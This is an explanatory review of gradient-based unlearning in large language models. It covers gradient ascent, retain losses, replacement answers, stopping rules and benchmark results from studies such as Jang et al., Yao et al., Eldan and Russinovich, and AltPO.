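# Gradient-based unlearning in large language models: preprocessing costs, robustness and benchmarks

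## What it means to make a language model forget

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of chosen training data from a trained model. The problem predates chatbots. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) find it in a paper from more than two decades ago on support vector machines, an early kind of classifier. They say the hope that unlearning could help companies honour the European "right to be forgotten" emerged around 2016. The most common methods for large language models (LLMs), the networks behind systems such as ChatGPT, are gradient-based. Engineers train the finished model a little further, on an objective meant to make it behave as though it had never seen certain text.

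### How a fact gets into the weights

A language model takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token, meaning a word or piece of a word, that might come next. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it. Suppose the training text includes one sentence about an invented person: "Orla Venn grew up in Skerrow and repairs church organs." Training has the model predict each token from the ones before it, and the prediction loss, also called cross-entropy, measures how badly it does. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, write it as

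loss = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where xₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability the model gives it. The sum comes from a product. In the notation of *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2024), the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that product.

A model that has not been trained on text about Venn might give "Skerrow" a probability of one in a million after "Orla Venn grew up in". That token then adds 13.8 to the loss. Once training has raised the probability to 0.9, it adds only 0.1. But even without training on text about Venn, a model might give "organs" a probability of 0.2 after "repairs church", because organs are among the things people repair in churches.

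Training lowers the loss in small steps. The gradient gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly, so subtracting a small multiple of the gradient from the weights lowers the loss. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a smaller set of chosen texts after the main training run. Gradient ascent, the simplest way to make a language model forget, adds the multiple of the gradient instead of subtracting it, which raises the loss on those texts.

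Each step on the Venn sentence changes a great many weights by tiny amounts, and the model also uses those weights for other sentences. Prenkaj, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Routing for Unlearning*, contrast a model with a database, where deletion means removing a row at a known place, because a model has no such row.

### Who wants deletion, and why nobody simply retrains

Privacy was the first motivation for making language models forget. Jang and colleagues cite Iruda, a chatbot that gave out real people's exact home addresses and bank account numbers and in 2021 became the first AI system to face a lawsuit under South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act. In the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand, with exceptions, that companies erase their personal data. Machine-learning researchers often read the article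 as covering trained models too, though Bogen and colleagues stress that this is still in dispute. A similar question is now open in India, where the Delhi High Court held on 29 May 2026 that the right to be forgotten is part of the fundamental right to privacy. The case concerned online court records, and most of the experts consulted for *Individual privacy gets into AI tangle* (Mishra, 2026) saw difficulties in applying the ruling to AI models.

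Copyright holders have a different complaint. AI firms now tell musicians, for instance, that a model can drop their songs after training, a claim that Houghton (2026) is suspicious of in *Can AI Unlearn Music?* US copyright law protects expression but not facts. The publisher of a book about Venn could therefore object to a model reciting its paragraphs but not to a model stating her occupation, though Venn herself might object to that.

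Hazardous knowledge, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, may not trace to a single document. In *Rethinking Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) distinguish between removing the influence of particular data and removing a capability. They consider removing a capability the more practical aim for safety, while removing the influence of data often matters most for intellectual property.

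A company can meet a deletion request by removing the text from the corpus and retraining the model, but Jang and colleagues object that every new request would then require another training run. The company could batch the requests, as Bogen and colleagues point out, but thousands of people might make them, and each batch would still mean discarding the entire previous run. Retraining also requires the full training corpus, which people outside the company rarely have.

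Hard figures for the time and money involved are scarce. IBM's Korean-language explainer *원하지 않는 콘텐츠를 “잊도록” 대형 언어 모델을 학습시키기* (roughly, "Training large language models to 'forget' unwanted content") compares months and millions of dollars for retraining with 224 seconds for one unlearning run on a Llama model. That run lowered a toxicity score from 15.4% to 4.8%. Reducing toxicity is a looser goal than erasing particular documents, so the retraining and unlearning figures are not for the same result.

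### The model that never saw the data

The forget set contains the examples whose influence the engineers want to remove, which here are the Venn sentence and any other text about her. In the formal definition, the retain set is the rest of the training data, and the retrained model is the result of running the same training procedure from scratch on the retain set.

In practice, the forget and retain sets are defined more loosely. Liu and colleagues note that the forget set need not come from the training corpus, since people can write or generate text that represents the target. The retain set is usually just a sample, used to preserve the model's other knowledge and abilities during unlearning. *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* divides the retain set into close neighbours of the forget set (for Venn, biographies of other organ repairers) and general knowledge.

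Someone also has to decide what an unlearning request covers. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan et al., 2025) distinguishes requests to forget particular passages from requests to forget an entity. A request to forget a passage already specifies the forget set, but if the request is to forget Orla Venn, an engineer must assemble texts about her and decide whether a history of the Skerrow parish organ counts. Many researchers avoid this difficulty by first fine-tuning a model on invented facts, so that they know exactly where the target came from. *A Survey of Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Li, Geng et al., 2025) treats unlearning fine-tuned facts as a separate paradigm from unlearning what a model learned in its main training run, where one fact may have come from many documents.

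Exact unlearning produces a model statistically indistinguishable from one retrained without the deleted text. Training involves random choices, so the comparison is between distributions over possible models rather than two particular sets of weights. Besides full retraining, the best-known method is SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated) training. The developer splits the data into parts and saves intermediate copies of the model, so a deletion requires retraining only from a copy that had not yet seen the deleted text. The guarantee holds only if the developer set up this scheme before training. Bogen and colleagues give Llama 3 405B as an example of a model that nobody can fit into such a scheme afterwards.

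Approximate unlearning accepts some distance from the retrained model in return for a manageable cost. A formal version, which Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) give in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, bounds that distance with two numbers, ε and δ:

Pr(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε × Pr(retrained model is in T) + δ

for every set T of possible models. With ε and δ both at zero, the two distributions coincide and unlearning is exact again. At ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, no outcome can be more than about 10.5% likelier after unlearning than after retraining. Prenkaj and colleagues consider such certificates impractical for LLMs, so most work on these models is approximate in a weaker sense, with tests standing where a proof would be.

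The tests compare models' behaviour rather than their weights. According to work reviewed in *Machine Unlearning* (2024), weights are a poor measure because many different settings of them could count as successful unlearning, and the retrained model is only one. For most LLMs, nobody has trained that model, so its behaviour is unknown. Qiu and colleagues therefore set a simpler goal, that the model should no longer memorize the forget set and should preserve everything else.

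That goal is easy to overshoot. Nothing in a retrained model's data would lead it to produce "Skerrow", but it would still give "organs" a probability of 0.2. A model that gave both words zero would be noticeably different from one that had never been trained on text about Venn. Bogen and colleagues observe that even a retrained model may generate a phone number absent from its data, or reveal something about a person's health by combining details in the prompt with patterns from similar people.

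### One objective, two terms

Most gradient-based methods minimize a single quantity, which Liu and colleagues set out in general form:

forget loss + λ × retain loss

The number λ, zero or higher, sets how much weight the rest of the model's knowledge gets. Methods differ most in their forget loss. A common choice is the negative of the prediction loss on the forget set, so that minimizing the total raises the loss on the Venn sentence. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026) describes this choice and then questions it. Another choice is the ordinary prediction loss on a replacement answer such as "I don't know".

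For the retain loss there are two standard options. One is cross-entropy on the retain set, exactly as in normal training. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model. At each position in the retained text it compares the original model's probability p₀(v) for every token v in the vocabulary with the current model's p(v):

KL = Σᵥ p₀(v) log (p₀(v) / p(v))

KL divergence is zero when the model being trained and the original model make identical predictions. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gives to the token that actually comes next. KL divergence keeps the model's whole distribution of predictions close to the original's, including the original's mistakes, and it requires the original model's outputs.

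Both terms pull on the same weights. Write F for the gradient of the forget loss and R for the gradient of the retain loss. A small step of size η on the combined objective changes the forget loss by roughly

−η (F·F + λ F·R)

where F·R is negative if the gradients point in opposing directions. With F = (1, 0), R = (−2, 1) and λ = 1, the bracket comes to 1 − 2 = −1, and the forget loss goes up: a step meant to make the model forget has undone some of the forgetting. *CURE* (2026), a study of recommendation systems built on language models, analyses this failure and found the descent direction switching often during the early steps of an existing unlearning method. *Spectral Saliency for Machine Unlearning* (2026) contains a proof for single directions in weight space. Where the two gradients conflict strongly enough along a direction, any update along it that improves one objective must worsen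 the other, provided the step is small.

Ordinary words account for part of the conflict, because a phrase like "grew up in" appears in thousands of biographies, while "Skerrow" is specific to Venn. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) measures a token's conflict as the smallest degradation on the retain set with which the model can fully suppress that token. Structural words should score high on this measure, and names like Skerrow should score low.

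In *SOUL*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2024) name two ways to lose the balance between forgetting and retention. Over-forgetting, the usual fault of gradient ascent, damages abilities that were meant to be kept. Under-forgetting can occur when engineers fine-tune only on the retain set and expect the unwanted material to fade. *GRU* (2025) describes the same trade-off, in which better general performance typically means weaker unlearning, and proposes correcting the gradient's direction so that forgetting proceeds only where it does not harm retention.

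### Why first-order methods became the default

A first-order update uses only the gradient of the loss. A second-order update also uses curvature, meaning how the gradient changes as the weights move, to rescale the step. A zeroth-order update changes the weights slightly, compares the resulting losses and estimates the direction of the step from the difference, without computing a gradient.

Gradient-based unlearning can use the first-order optimizers that developers already use to train LLMs. Shankar and colleagues say gradient-based methods dominate because of this compatibility and because they scale easily to billions of weights. By contrast, using full curvature requires the Hessian, a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights, or about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries for a model with 7 billion weights. The classical second-order step also requires the inverse of this matrix. Liu and colleagues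 say LLM researchers seldom use influence functions, which estimate how each training example affected the weights, because they require so much computation and the available approximations are inaccurate.

First-order optimizers are the default more because they are convenient than because they give the best results. Jia and colleagues used Sophia, an optimizer that estimates only the diagonal of the Hessian, and it consistently outperformed first-order unlearning across their tasks. In *Downgrade to Upgrade*, Lang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that zeroth-order updates make forgetting less precise but more robust to later changes to the weights.

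### Suppression and removal

Suppression stops a model from showing knowledge that its weights still hold, while removal takes the knowledge out of the weights. If a model answers "I have no information about Orla Venn", the answer alone does not show which has happened. Bogen and colleagues class most unlearning methods for generative models as suppression. They consider these methods closer to alignment, the training that steers a model towards acceptable behaviour, than to unlearning in the original sense.

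Shankar and colleagues put a middle level between the two, at which the internal traces weaken but partial recovery is still possible. At their top level, true forgetting, the model is equivalent to the retrained model, and no method in their survey reached it. Hughes (2026), in *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, reports that information that looks forgotten can still be recovered. Lang and colleagues note that further fine-tuning (relearning) or storing the weights at lower precision (quantization) can bring material back.

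Whether suppression is enough depends on the request. Shankar and colleagues judge it adequate for preventing verbatim copying of protected text, where an adversary sees only outputs, but inadequate for hazardous knowledge, where an adversary may have the weights. Some of the lawyers in Mishra's article would also accept it for privacy, and want the effort to go into preventing disclosure. Bogen and colleagues doubt that it would satisfy a statute that explicitly required training data to be removed.

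### Two meanings of "preprocessing"

The literature uses "preprocessing" for two different tasks, one before training and one after. Jang and colleagues use "data preprocessing" for the first, which is cleaning the corpus by removing or deduplicating material. They argue that software can spot well-formatted items such as social security numbers, but that much private information depends on context and has no fixed format. Cleaning also comes too late for a deletion request that arrives after training, unless the developer trains the model again.

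Preprocessing in the narrower sense is the work required before unlearning can start. Qiu and colleagues describe methods that generate substitute answers with a second LLM, pick out a core subset of the forget set, or locate the weights to change. In Venn's case, cleaning would remove her sentence from the corpus before the model was trained on it. Preprocessing happens after that training, when someone collects texts about her, drafts the answers the model should give instead, gathers other people's biographies for the retain set, and perhaps computes which weights to leave alone. Cleaning requires a new training run each time the list of unwanted text grows, while preprocessing ranges from gathering a few passages to training a helper model.

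## Gradient ascent as a substitute for cleaning the training data (2022–2023)

Before 2022, engineers who wanted to keep private text out of a language model's answers mainly cleaned the training data or trained with differential privacy, which limits how much any single example can affect the finished model. Jang and colleagues objected that cleaning requires retraining the model for each request, which is also true of differential privacy. Differential privacy also requires a uniform definition of where private information begins and ends, and ordinary language has no such definition. Jang and colleagues instead used gradient ascent on the unwanted passage alone, with no retain set and a handful of updates.

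### Deciding when a passage is forgotten

Ascent has no natural end, because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. Jang and colleagues therefore needed a stopping rule, and they built it from two scores. Memorization accuracy (MA) is the share of positions at which the model's likeliest next token is the true one:

MA(x) = (1 / (T − 1)) Σₜ 1[argmax p(· | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) = xₜ]

Here T is the length of the passage, the sum runs from t = 1 to T − 1, and the bracket counts 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise. Extraction likelihood (EL) imitates an attacker who supplies the opening of a passage and lets the model continue:

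ELₙ(x) = (1 / (T − n)) Σₜ overlapₙ(f(x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), (xₜ, …, x_T))

The function f gives the model's continuation, and the overlap is the fraction of n-token runs in that continuation that also occur in the true remainder. The sum runs from t = 1 to T − n, so it covers both weak attacks with short openings and strong attacks with long ones. Suppose n is 2, each word is a token, and the attacker types "Orla Venn grew up in". If the model continues "Skerrow and repairs old clocks", and two of those four word pairs occur in the true remainder, the overlap is 0.5. Jang and colleagues set n to 10, so only runs of ten matching tokens counted.

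They call a passage forgotten once both scores are no higher than their averages on text the model never trained on. For GPT-Neo, a family of open models trained on a public corpus called the Pile, they computed the averages from 10,000 held-out passages. For the model with 2.7 billion weights, the thresholds were 5.53% for EL and 34.02% for MA. That MA means the model correctly predicts about a third of the tokens in unfamiliar text, as it might predict "organs" after "repairs church".

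The rule sets a maximum score but no minimum. In one run on a single passage, the 2.7B model's MA dropped to 3.0%, which passes, although a model that had never seen the passage would probably score far higher. The rule also requires suitable text that the model has not seen. Such text was easy to find with the Pile, but *Deciphering the Impact of Pretraining Data on Large Language Models* (2024) notes that developers' data filtering is usually too opaque for anyone to be sure what a model has not seen.

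When Jang and colleagues unlearned several passages together, they applied the thresholds to the passages' average scores. *To Each (Textual Sequence) Its Own* (2024) objects that a good average can hide individual passages that an attacker could still extract. Scores pushed too low can also reveal which passages were unlearned to an attacker with access to the weights.

### The GPT-Neo results

The targets came from a public extraction challenge, whose organizers had picked 15,000 passages of 200 tokens that models reproduce fairly easily. Jang and colleagues drew 32 at random, ran ascent until the group met both thresholds, and averaged the results over five such draws. They checked for damage with nine classification benchmarks, mostly on common sense and science, and four dialogue tasks.

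| GPT-Neo size | EL (%) | MA (%) | Mean benchmark accuracy (%) | Dialogue score (F1) | Perplexity on the Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125M | 30.9 → 1.0 | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17.8 → 577.6 |
| 1.3B | 67.6 → 1.9 | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 11.5 → 15.8 |
| 2.7B | 70.4 → 1.6 | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 | 10.4 → 17.9 |

The largest model's benchmark scores barely fell, while the smallest model nearly lost the ability to hold a conversation. Larger models also needed fewer passes over the text, with an average of 10.8 for the 2.7B model and 17.2 for the 125M model.

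Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, got worse, rising by about 70% even in the 2.7B model. Jang and colleagues suggest that ascent flattens the model's probabilities but mostly leaves the top choice in place, which would explain the steady benchmark scores. They therefore consider perplexity a poor measure of damage here. But many applications sample from the whole distribution, so the flattening matters for them. *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (2024), which used the same challenge data and GPT-Neo models, lists dispersed gradients and unbounded loss among the faults of ascent.

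The 2022 abstract also reported that ascent sometimes made models substantially better. This claim was based on the best runs on Lambada, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. The 2.7B model's score rose from 62.2% to 70.1%, but another draw of 32 passages lowered the same model's score to 56.9%, so much of the gain may have been luck. Jang and colleagues left the claim out of the abstract of the version they published in 2023.

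Jang and colleagues compared gradient ascent with deduplication using OPT, a family of models trained partly on a deduplicated version of the Pile, because the models from an earlier deduplication study were not public. The 2.7B OPT model had an EL of 25.6% on the target passages, compared with 1.6% after gradient ascent. OPT's training data differed in other ways too, so the gap cannot be attributed to deduplication alone.

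The comparison of computation is less ambiguous. Jang and colleagues report that retraining takes 3,500,000 times as much computation as unlearning. Their operation counts yield about that ratio for the 1.3B model and about 4.3 million for the 2.7B. Unlearning 32 passages of 200 tokens, read 10.8 times, means processing about 69,000 tokens, whereas training the OPT model took roughly 300 billion. The count leaves out checking EL, which takes up to 190 generated continuations per passage, but the saving would still be enormous with it included.

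### More passages, and different kinds of text

Problems appeared with larger requests. When Jang and colleagues unlearned 128 passages at once, the 2.7B model's mean accuracy ended between 34.8% and 50.2%, depending on which passages were drawn. Splitting the 128 into four groups of 32 and unlearning one group after another caused almost no loss of accuracy. Earlier groups stayed forgotten, and later ones needed only one or two passes.

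They suspect that the later groups were unlearned quickly because the challenge passages resemble one another. If so, ascent on one group was already erasing text outside it. This saves work when the other text is also due to be unlearned, but it is a problem when the model should retain that text.

The effect of unlearning also depended on the kind of text. With eight passages and ten passes on the 1.3B model, unlearning emails from the Enron corpus lowered mean accuracy by 0.4 points, while unlearning the background sections of patents lowered it by 4.5. Legal text from the FreeLaw collection was the hardest to unlearn, and its EL was still 12.1% at the end, when most other kinds of text had reached zero. Jang and colleagues observed that unlearning structured text, such as lists of email addresses or code, tended to do less harm than unlearning ordinary prose, but they did not establish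 why. One plausible reason is that a list of addresses has little in common with the sentences in the benchmarks.

### Why ordinary data became necessary

In *Large Language Model Unlearning*, Yao, Xu and Liu (2023) used gradient ascent to stop models from giving harmful answers, reciting copyrighted text and repeating false statements, without trying to match a retrained model. They accepted gibberish or blank space as a response to a harmful question because examples of bad answers are cheap to collect and good answers are expensive to write.

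They first found that the loss predicts behaviour poorly. After about 200 batches of plain ascent on OPT-1.3B, the loss on the harmful answers had passed 60, but the model still gave harmful answers. Their formula sums the loss over tokens, so a single token with a probability of 10⁻²⁶ can raise it to about 60. The loss also covers only the recorded answer, and the model can answer a question harmfully in many other ways.

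The harmful answers stopped after about 1,000 batches, but by then the model could respond with nonsense to ordinary questions too. When asked which language all people in Europe speak, it printed an answer label over and over. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) later offered a theory of this kind of breakdown under the name catastrophic collapse.

Yao and colleagues' remedy combines three losses, where θ stands for the weights and each ε sets the strength of one term:

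θ ← θ − ε₁∇L_forget − ε₂∇L_random − ε₃∇L_normal

L_forget is the gradient ascent term. They compute it only on the unwanted answer, not the question, which they found much more effective. L_random is the ordinary loss on irrelevant answers paired with the harmful questions. L_normal is the KL divergence from the original model on normal data. They first tried plain cross-entropy on this data, but it did not preserve performance well.

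The random answers serve partly to keep the model writing grammatical sentences while it forgets. Yao and colleagues also give a mathematical reason. Let g be the gradient of the loss on the unwanted answer and r the gradient of the loss on the random one. With equal weights, a small step of size λ raises the loss on the unwanted answer by roughly

λ (g·g − g·r)

When g is small, g·g is smaller still, and plain ascent stalls. The second product can then provide most of the increase in loss, provided r points away from g. A randomly chosen answer isn't guaranteed to produce such an r, and Yao and colleagues only hope that some will. Later researchers wrote replacement answers deliberately.

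The normal data also had to match the format of the forget set. If the forget set consists of questions and answers and the normal data of book text, the model can take a shortcut and satisfy both objectives by producing nonsense after anything laid out as a question and fluent prose everywhere else. Yao and colleagues therefore paired harmful questions with TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions, and passages of a Harry Potter novel with text from other books. This meant finding harmless data that resembled the forget set, whereas Jang and colleagues had needed only the target passages and some unseen text for the thresholds.

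With the KL term, ascent cut OPT-1.3B's rate of harmful answers from 47% to 1%, and from 53% to 3% on harmful questions outside the forget set. Adding the random answers raised these rates to 6% and 7% but made the output far more varied. The larger OPT-2.7B and Llama 2 7B models did not show this benefit. With the random answers, both models' responses to harmful questions were less varied than Llama's were without them.

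Yao and colleagues also compared ascent with reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard way to train models towards answers people prefer. Ascent took about 2% of the computing time and gave harmful replies 1% of the time, against 4% for reinforcement learning, though blank replies counted as harmless, which favours ascent. In the Harry Potter test, the share of prompts that led Llama 2 to leak text fell from 81% to 0% or 1%, but the completions were mostly one character repeated, whereas a model not trained on the novel would have written some other story.

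### Forgetting text that resembles what must stay

Gradient ascent was originally supposed to remove a passage in a few steps without affecting the rest of the model. Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, using a reference model trained without the forget set. They trained a translation model with 220 million weights on German and English sentence pairs, mixed with extra ordinary sentence pairs and random ten-character strings.

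Their measure, generalized exposure, compares the loss L(x) on a forgotten example with the losses on unseen reference strings r:

g(x) = average over r of L(x) / (L(x) + L(r))

exposure(x) = log g(x) under the reference model − log g(x) under the unlearned model

An exposure of zero means that the two models agree. A positive value means that the unlearned model still shows too much memorization of the example. A negative value means that gradient ascent went too far, a failure that would have passed under Jang and colleagues' rule.

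Sixteen steps of gradient ascent on 512 random strings hardly affected translation quality, but the strings' exposure remained too high. With ordinary sentence pairs, exposure fell much faster, but translation quality also fell. The reference model, trained without those pairs, showed no such drop, so the method caused the damage. Baluta and colleagues attributed it to the model also forgetting similar sentences elsewhere in the training data. They concluded that ascent might need simultaneous descent on the retain set.

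This result fits what Jang and colleagues saw with patents and email lists, although one small translation model is weak evidence about chatbots. The result suggests that ascent alone is best suited to unusual, isolated strings such as a password or an account number. A biography is harder to unlearn because so much of its text resembles other biographies.

Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, give a theoretical reason, working with image classifiers and logistic regression rather than language models. Suppose the forget set F is a random sample of the training data. To a retrained model its examples are simply new data, so accuracy on them should match accuracy on a test set:

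Pr(|test accuracy − forget accuracy| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2|F|ε²)

For 500 examples, the chance of a gap of ten percentage points is below one in 10,000. Pushing accuracy on the forget set well below test accuracy therefore moves the model away from the retrained one. In some of the logistic regression cases, the retrained solution and the solution that ascent and descent approach lie on opposite sides of the original model, so it would be better to leave the original model unchanged.

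The argument is weaker against Jang and colleagues' experiments because their passages were heavily memorized, with an MA of 93% compared with 34% for unseen text. Ascent could therefore reduce memorization a long way before overshooting. The difficulty is knowing when to stop. In Mavrothalassitis and colleagues' image experiments, most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. Even for ten random images, success depended on choosing the right learning rate and stopping point, which nobody would know beforehand in practice.

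Adding gradient descent on retained data does not always stop gradient ascent from erasing what the model should keep. In one example from *UNO* (2025), a model that generated handwritten digits forgot the digit 1 after 49 steps, but it also forgot all the other digits, whether ascent was used alone or combined with descent.

*Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) reports a milder version of Yao and colleagues' problem with the loss. Four methods for forgetting a digit ended with nearly the same forget loss and no correct answers on that digit, but the distance between their outputs and the retrained model's varied 58-fold. Zhao and colleagues also developed scores to predict side effects before unlearning in a billion-parameter language model. For three methods that include a retain term, the scores partly predicted which retained examples would change most,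 with correlations between 0.26 and 0.49. Simpler measures, such as each example's loss, did about as well, and the scores could not yet predict the size of the changes.

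## Replacement answers, retain sets and other preparation (2023–2026)

Gradient ascent lowers the probability of an unwanted token but does not specify which token should replace it. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) illustrates this with the prompt "Harry Potter's two best friends are", for which Llama 2 7B gives almost all of the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". Lowering the probability of "Ron" takes many steps, because the gradient is small when the token's probability is high, and the model would then probably name "Hermione" first. On a line such as "Hello. My name is Harry", ascent mostly makes the model less likely to predict a name after "my name is".

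Training a model to produce different output requires a suitable replacement at every position in the text. The ideal replacement is what a model retrained without that text would have predicted. No version of Llama 2 trained without Harry Potter exists, so Eldan and Russinovich estimated what it would have predicted.

### Estimating the missing model's predictions

Their forget set contained the Harry Potter books (2.1 million tokens) and another million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. They first trained a copy of Llama 2 further on this text to produce what they call the reinforced model. This model generates Harry Potter content after even a slight hint, and completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione. Tokens that score higher in this model than in the original are probably tied to the books.

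They also built a dictionary by giving GPT-4 random passages and asking it to list expressions peculiar to the books, with a generic substitute for each. The dictionary had about 1,500 entries, such as "Mystic Academy" for "Hogwarts" and "Jon" for "Harry". They then replaced these expressions with their substitutes and recorded the original model's predictions for the altered text.

The next step combines the two sets of predictions. It uses logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities:

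v_generic = v_disguised − α × max(0, v_reinforced − v_disguised)

Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5. Suppose the text is "Orla Venn grew up in Skerrow" and the dictionary replaces "Orla Venn" with "Anna Bell". Given the disguised text, the original model might score "Skerrow" at 6, because nearby sentences about organs still hint at the town, and "London" at 5. The reinforced model, given the undisguised text, scores "Skerrow" at 9 and "London" at 4. The final score for "Skerrow" is 6 − 5 × (9 − 6) = −9. "London" stays at 5, because the reinforced model did not raise its score, and becomes the label.

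Finally, they fine-tuned the original model for roughly 150 steps, with the unaltered text as input and the generic labels as targets. Substitution can produce inconsistent names, as in "Harry went up to him and said, 'Hi, my name is Jon'", so they left repeat appearances of a term out of the loss and lowered the scores of substitutes for terms that had already appeared.

A familiarity score based on 300 prompts fell from 0.290 to 0.007 after 120 steps, while accuracy on HellaSwag, a common-sense benchmark, fell from 57.7% to 55.7%. Without the dictionary, the method failed even on basic prompts such as the one about best friends. It could reach the same familiarity score without the reinforced model, but HellaSwag accuracy then fell to 54%. *Replay What Matters* (2026) describes the method only as an interpolation between the original and reinforced models, with no dictionary. A comparison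 that ran it that way would test only the reinforced-model component, which did not work alone.

Eldan and Russinovich's unlearned model answered "Who is Harry Potter?" by describing a British actor, writer and director. It gave him a talking cat and a dragon as best friends. Some knowledge also leaked, and the model still listed Hogwarts when asked for famous fictional schools. Eldan and Russinovich suspect that their forget set missed material outside the books, such as merchandise and the theme park. Invented answers about a fictional wizard do little harm, but a false career invented for a real person might do more harm than the fact it replaced.

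The abstract puts unlearning at about one GPU-hour, compared with 184,000 for training Llama 2 7B, but the paper's body describes half an hour on four GPUs, which is two GPU-hours. Both figures cover only the final fine-tuning. Eldan and Russinovich give no figures for the GPT-4 calls or for training the reinforced model, which took three passes over 3.1 million tokens and probably about as much compute as the final run. GPT-4's prior knowledge of the books also helped it identify their vocabulary. Eldan and Russinovich expect non-fiction to be harder to unlearn because it has fewer distinctive terms.

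### "I don't know" or a plausible falsehood

When the forget set consists of questions and answers, an engineer can replace whole answers instead of individual tokens. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of replacement in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, using TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. One question is what the parents of the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa do for a living. The model had learned that her father is a civil engineer and her mother is unemployed.

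Refusal training replaces the original answer with "I don't know", which takes no effort to write. Mekala and colleagues' method, AltPO, prompts the model to generate five new versions of the answer with different but plausible details. For this question, the model generated a florist and a chef; a dentist and a financial adviser; an audiologist and a vet; and, twice, a chef and a scientist.

Both methods used the same forget loss, taken from direct preference optimization (DPO), a technique for training models towards preferred answers:

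loss = −(2/β) log σ(β log [p(a) / p₀(a)] − β log [p(f) / p₀(f)])

Here a is the replacement answer, f is the answer to forget, p and p₀ are the probabilities under the current and original models, σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a setting. The loss falls as the replacement becomes more likely, and the old answer less likely, than under the original model. Training also uses an ordinary loss on the retain set.

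Mekala and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B to forget 10% of the authors (400 questions). They measured forget quality, a p-value from a statistical comparison with the retrained model, and counted anything above 0.05 as success. They also used GPT-4o mini to judge whether answers about the forgotten authors were coherent and consistent with the question.

| Replacement | Forget quality | Model utility (0.62 before) | Sensible answers about forgotten authors |
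|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.59 | 65% |
| Five plausible alternatives | 0.74 | 0.62 | 86% |

Both pass the test, and a p-value twice as high does not mean twice as much forgetting. Their answers differ more clearly. Asked about another author's father, the refusal-trained model produced "hh alloof. hopefully." Mekala and colleagues think training on a stock refusal changes the weights more because it is so unlike the model's normal answers. Refusal training did better on the smallest request, which was to forget 1% of the authors. All of its answers were sensible, compared with 83% of AltPO's.

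Refusal training can also suppress facts without removing them. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models from scratch on 10,000 invented biographies, then trained them to answer "I don't know" to questions about some of the people. When given the start of a biography instead of a question, the models still scored at least 98% at completing it. Krishnan and colleagues suggest that the models had only memorized a new response.

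Training on plausible alternative answers does not by itself erase the original answer. When Mekala and colleagues trained the model only towards the alternatives, a method they regard as close to Eldan and Russinovich's, forget quality was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵. On TOFU, the alternatives kept the model's answers readable, but most of the measured forgetting depended on also training against the original answer.

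Forget quality also depended on the number of alternative answers per question. It was 0.06 with one, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten. With only one alternative, the model's new false answers were also more confident.

Generating five alternative answers to each of 400 questions produces 2,000 answers. Mekala and colleagues cut the number of training passes from ten to two to keep the total amount of training the same, but they report no GPU-hours. A model that follows instructions badly may also include the true answer in an alternative. A base Llama 2 that had not been trained on the invented authors generated alternatives that worked about as well, with a forget quality of 0.71. Such a model is easy to find when the authors are invented, but for facts from the main training run, the method requires a capable model that hasn't learned them.

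Mekala and colleagues let developers decide whether an unlearned model should refuse to answer or make something up. A refusal adds no new falsehood about Orla Venn, but a model that refuses only when asked about her might reveal that someone had requested a deletion.

### Choosing what to protect

Preparing a retain set requires guessing what unlearning might damage. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) replaces the full retain set with a common substitute, a mixture of general text and material close to the forget set.

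*Opt-Out* (2024), a study of forgetting whole people, defines "close" with a rule that picks ten neighbours per target. Each neighbour's Wikipedia page and the target's must link to and mention each other, and the rule favours the pages viewed most over the past three years. The rule requires no expert judgement, but it works only for people famous enough to have a Wikipedia page.

Similarity in sentence structure matters as well as similarity in subject. *GRACE* (2026) cites earlier work by Chang and Lee in which the questions harmed most were those with a sentence structure similar to the forget examples. A question like "Where did Tom Reed grow up?" could therefore be at more risk than a passage on the history of organ building. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) found that no single kind of neighbour was best and that a varied mixture better balanced forgetting and retention. It also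 found that the usual practice of pairing each forget example with one retain example was inefficient.

*Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) goes furthest in this direction. Its retain set has four categories of questions. Some range from the target itself to distant topics, while others share only the target's sentence structure or vocabulary. In a test on the Challenger space shuttle disaster, training on this data improved every method except RMU, which alters a model's internal activations. An older data set tested retention on the same examples used in training, which hid how much else the models had forgotten.

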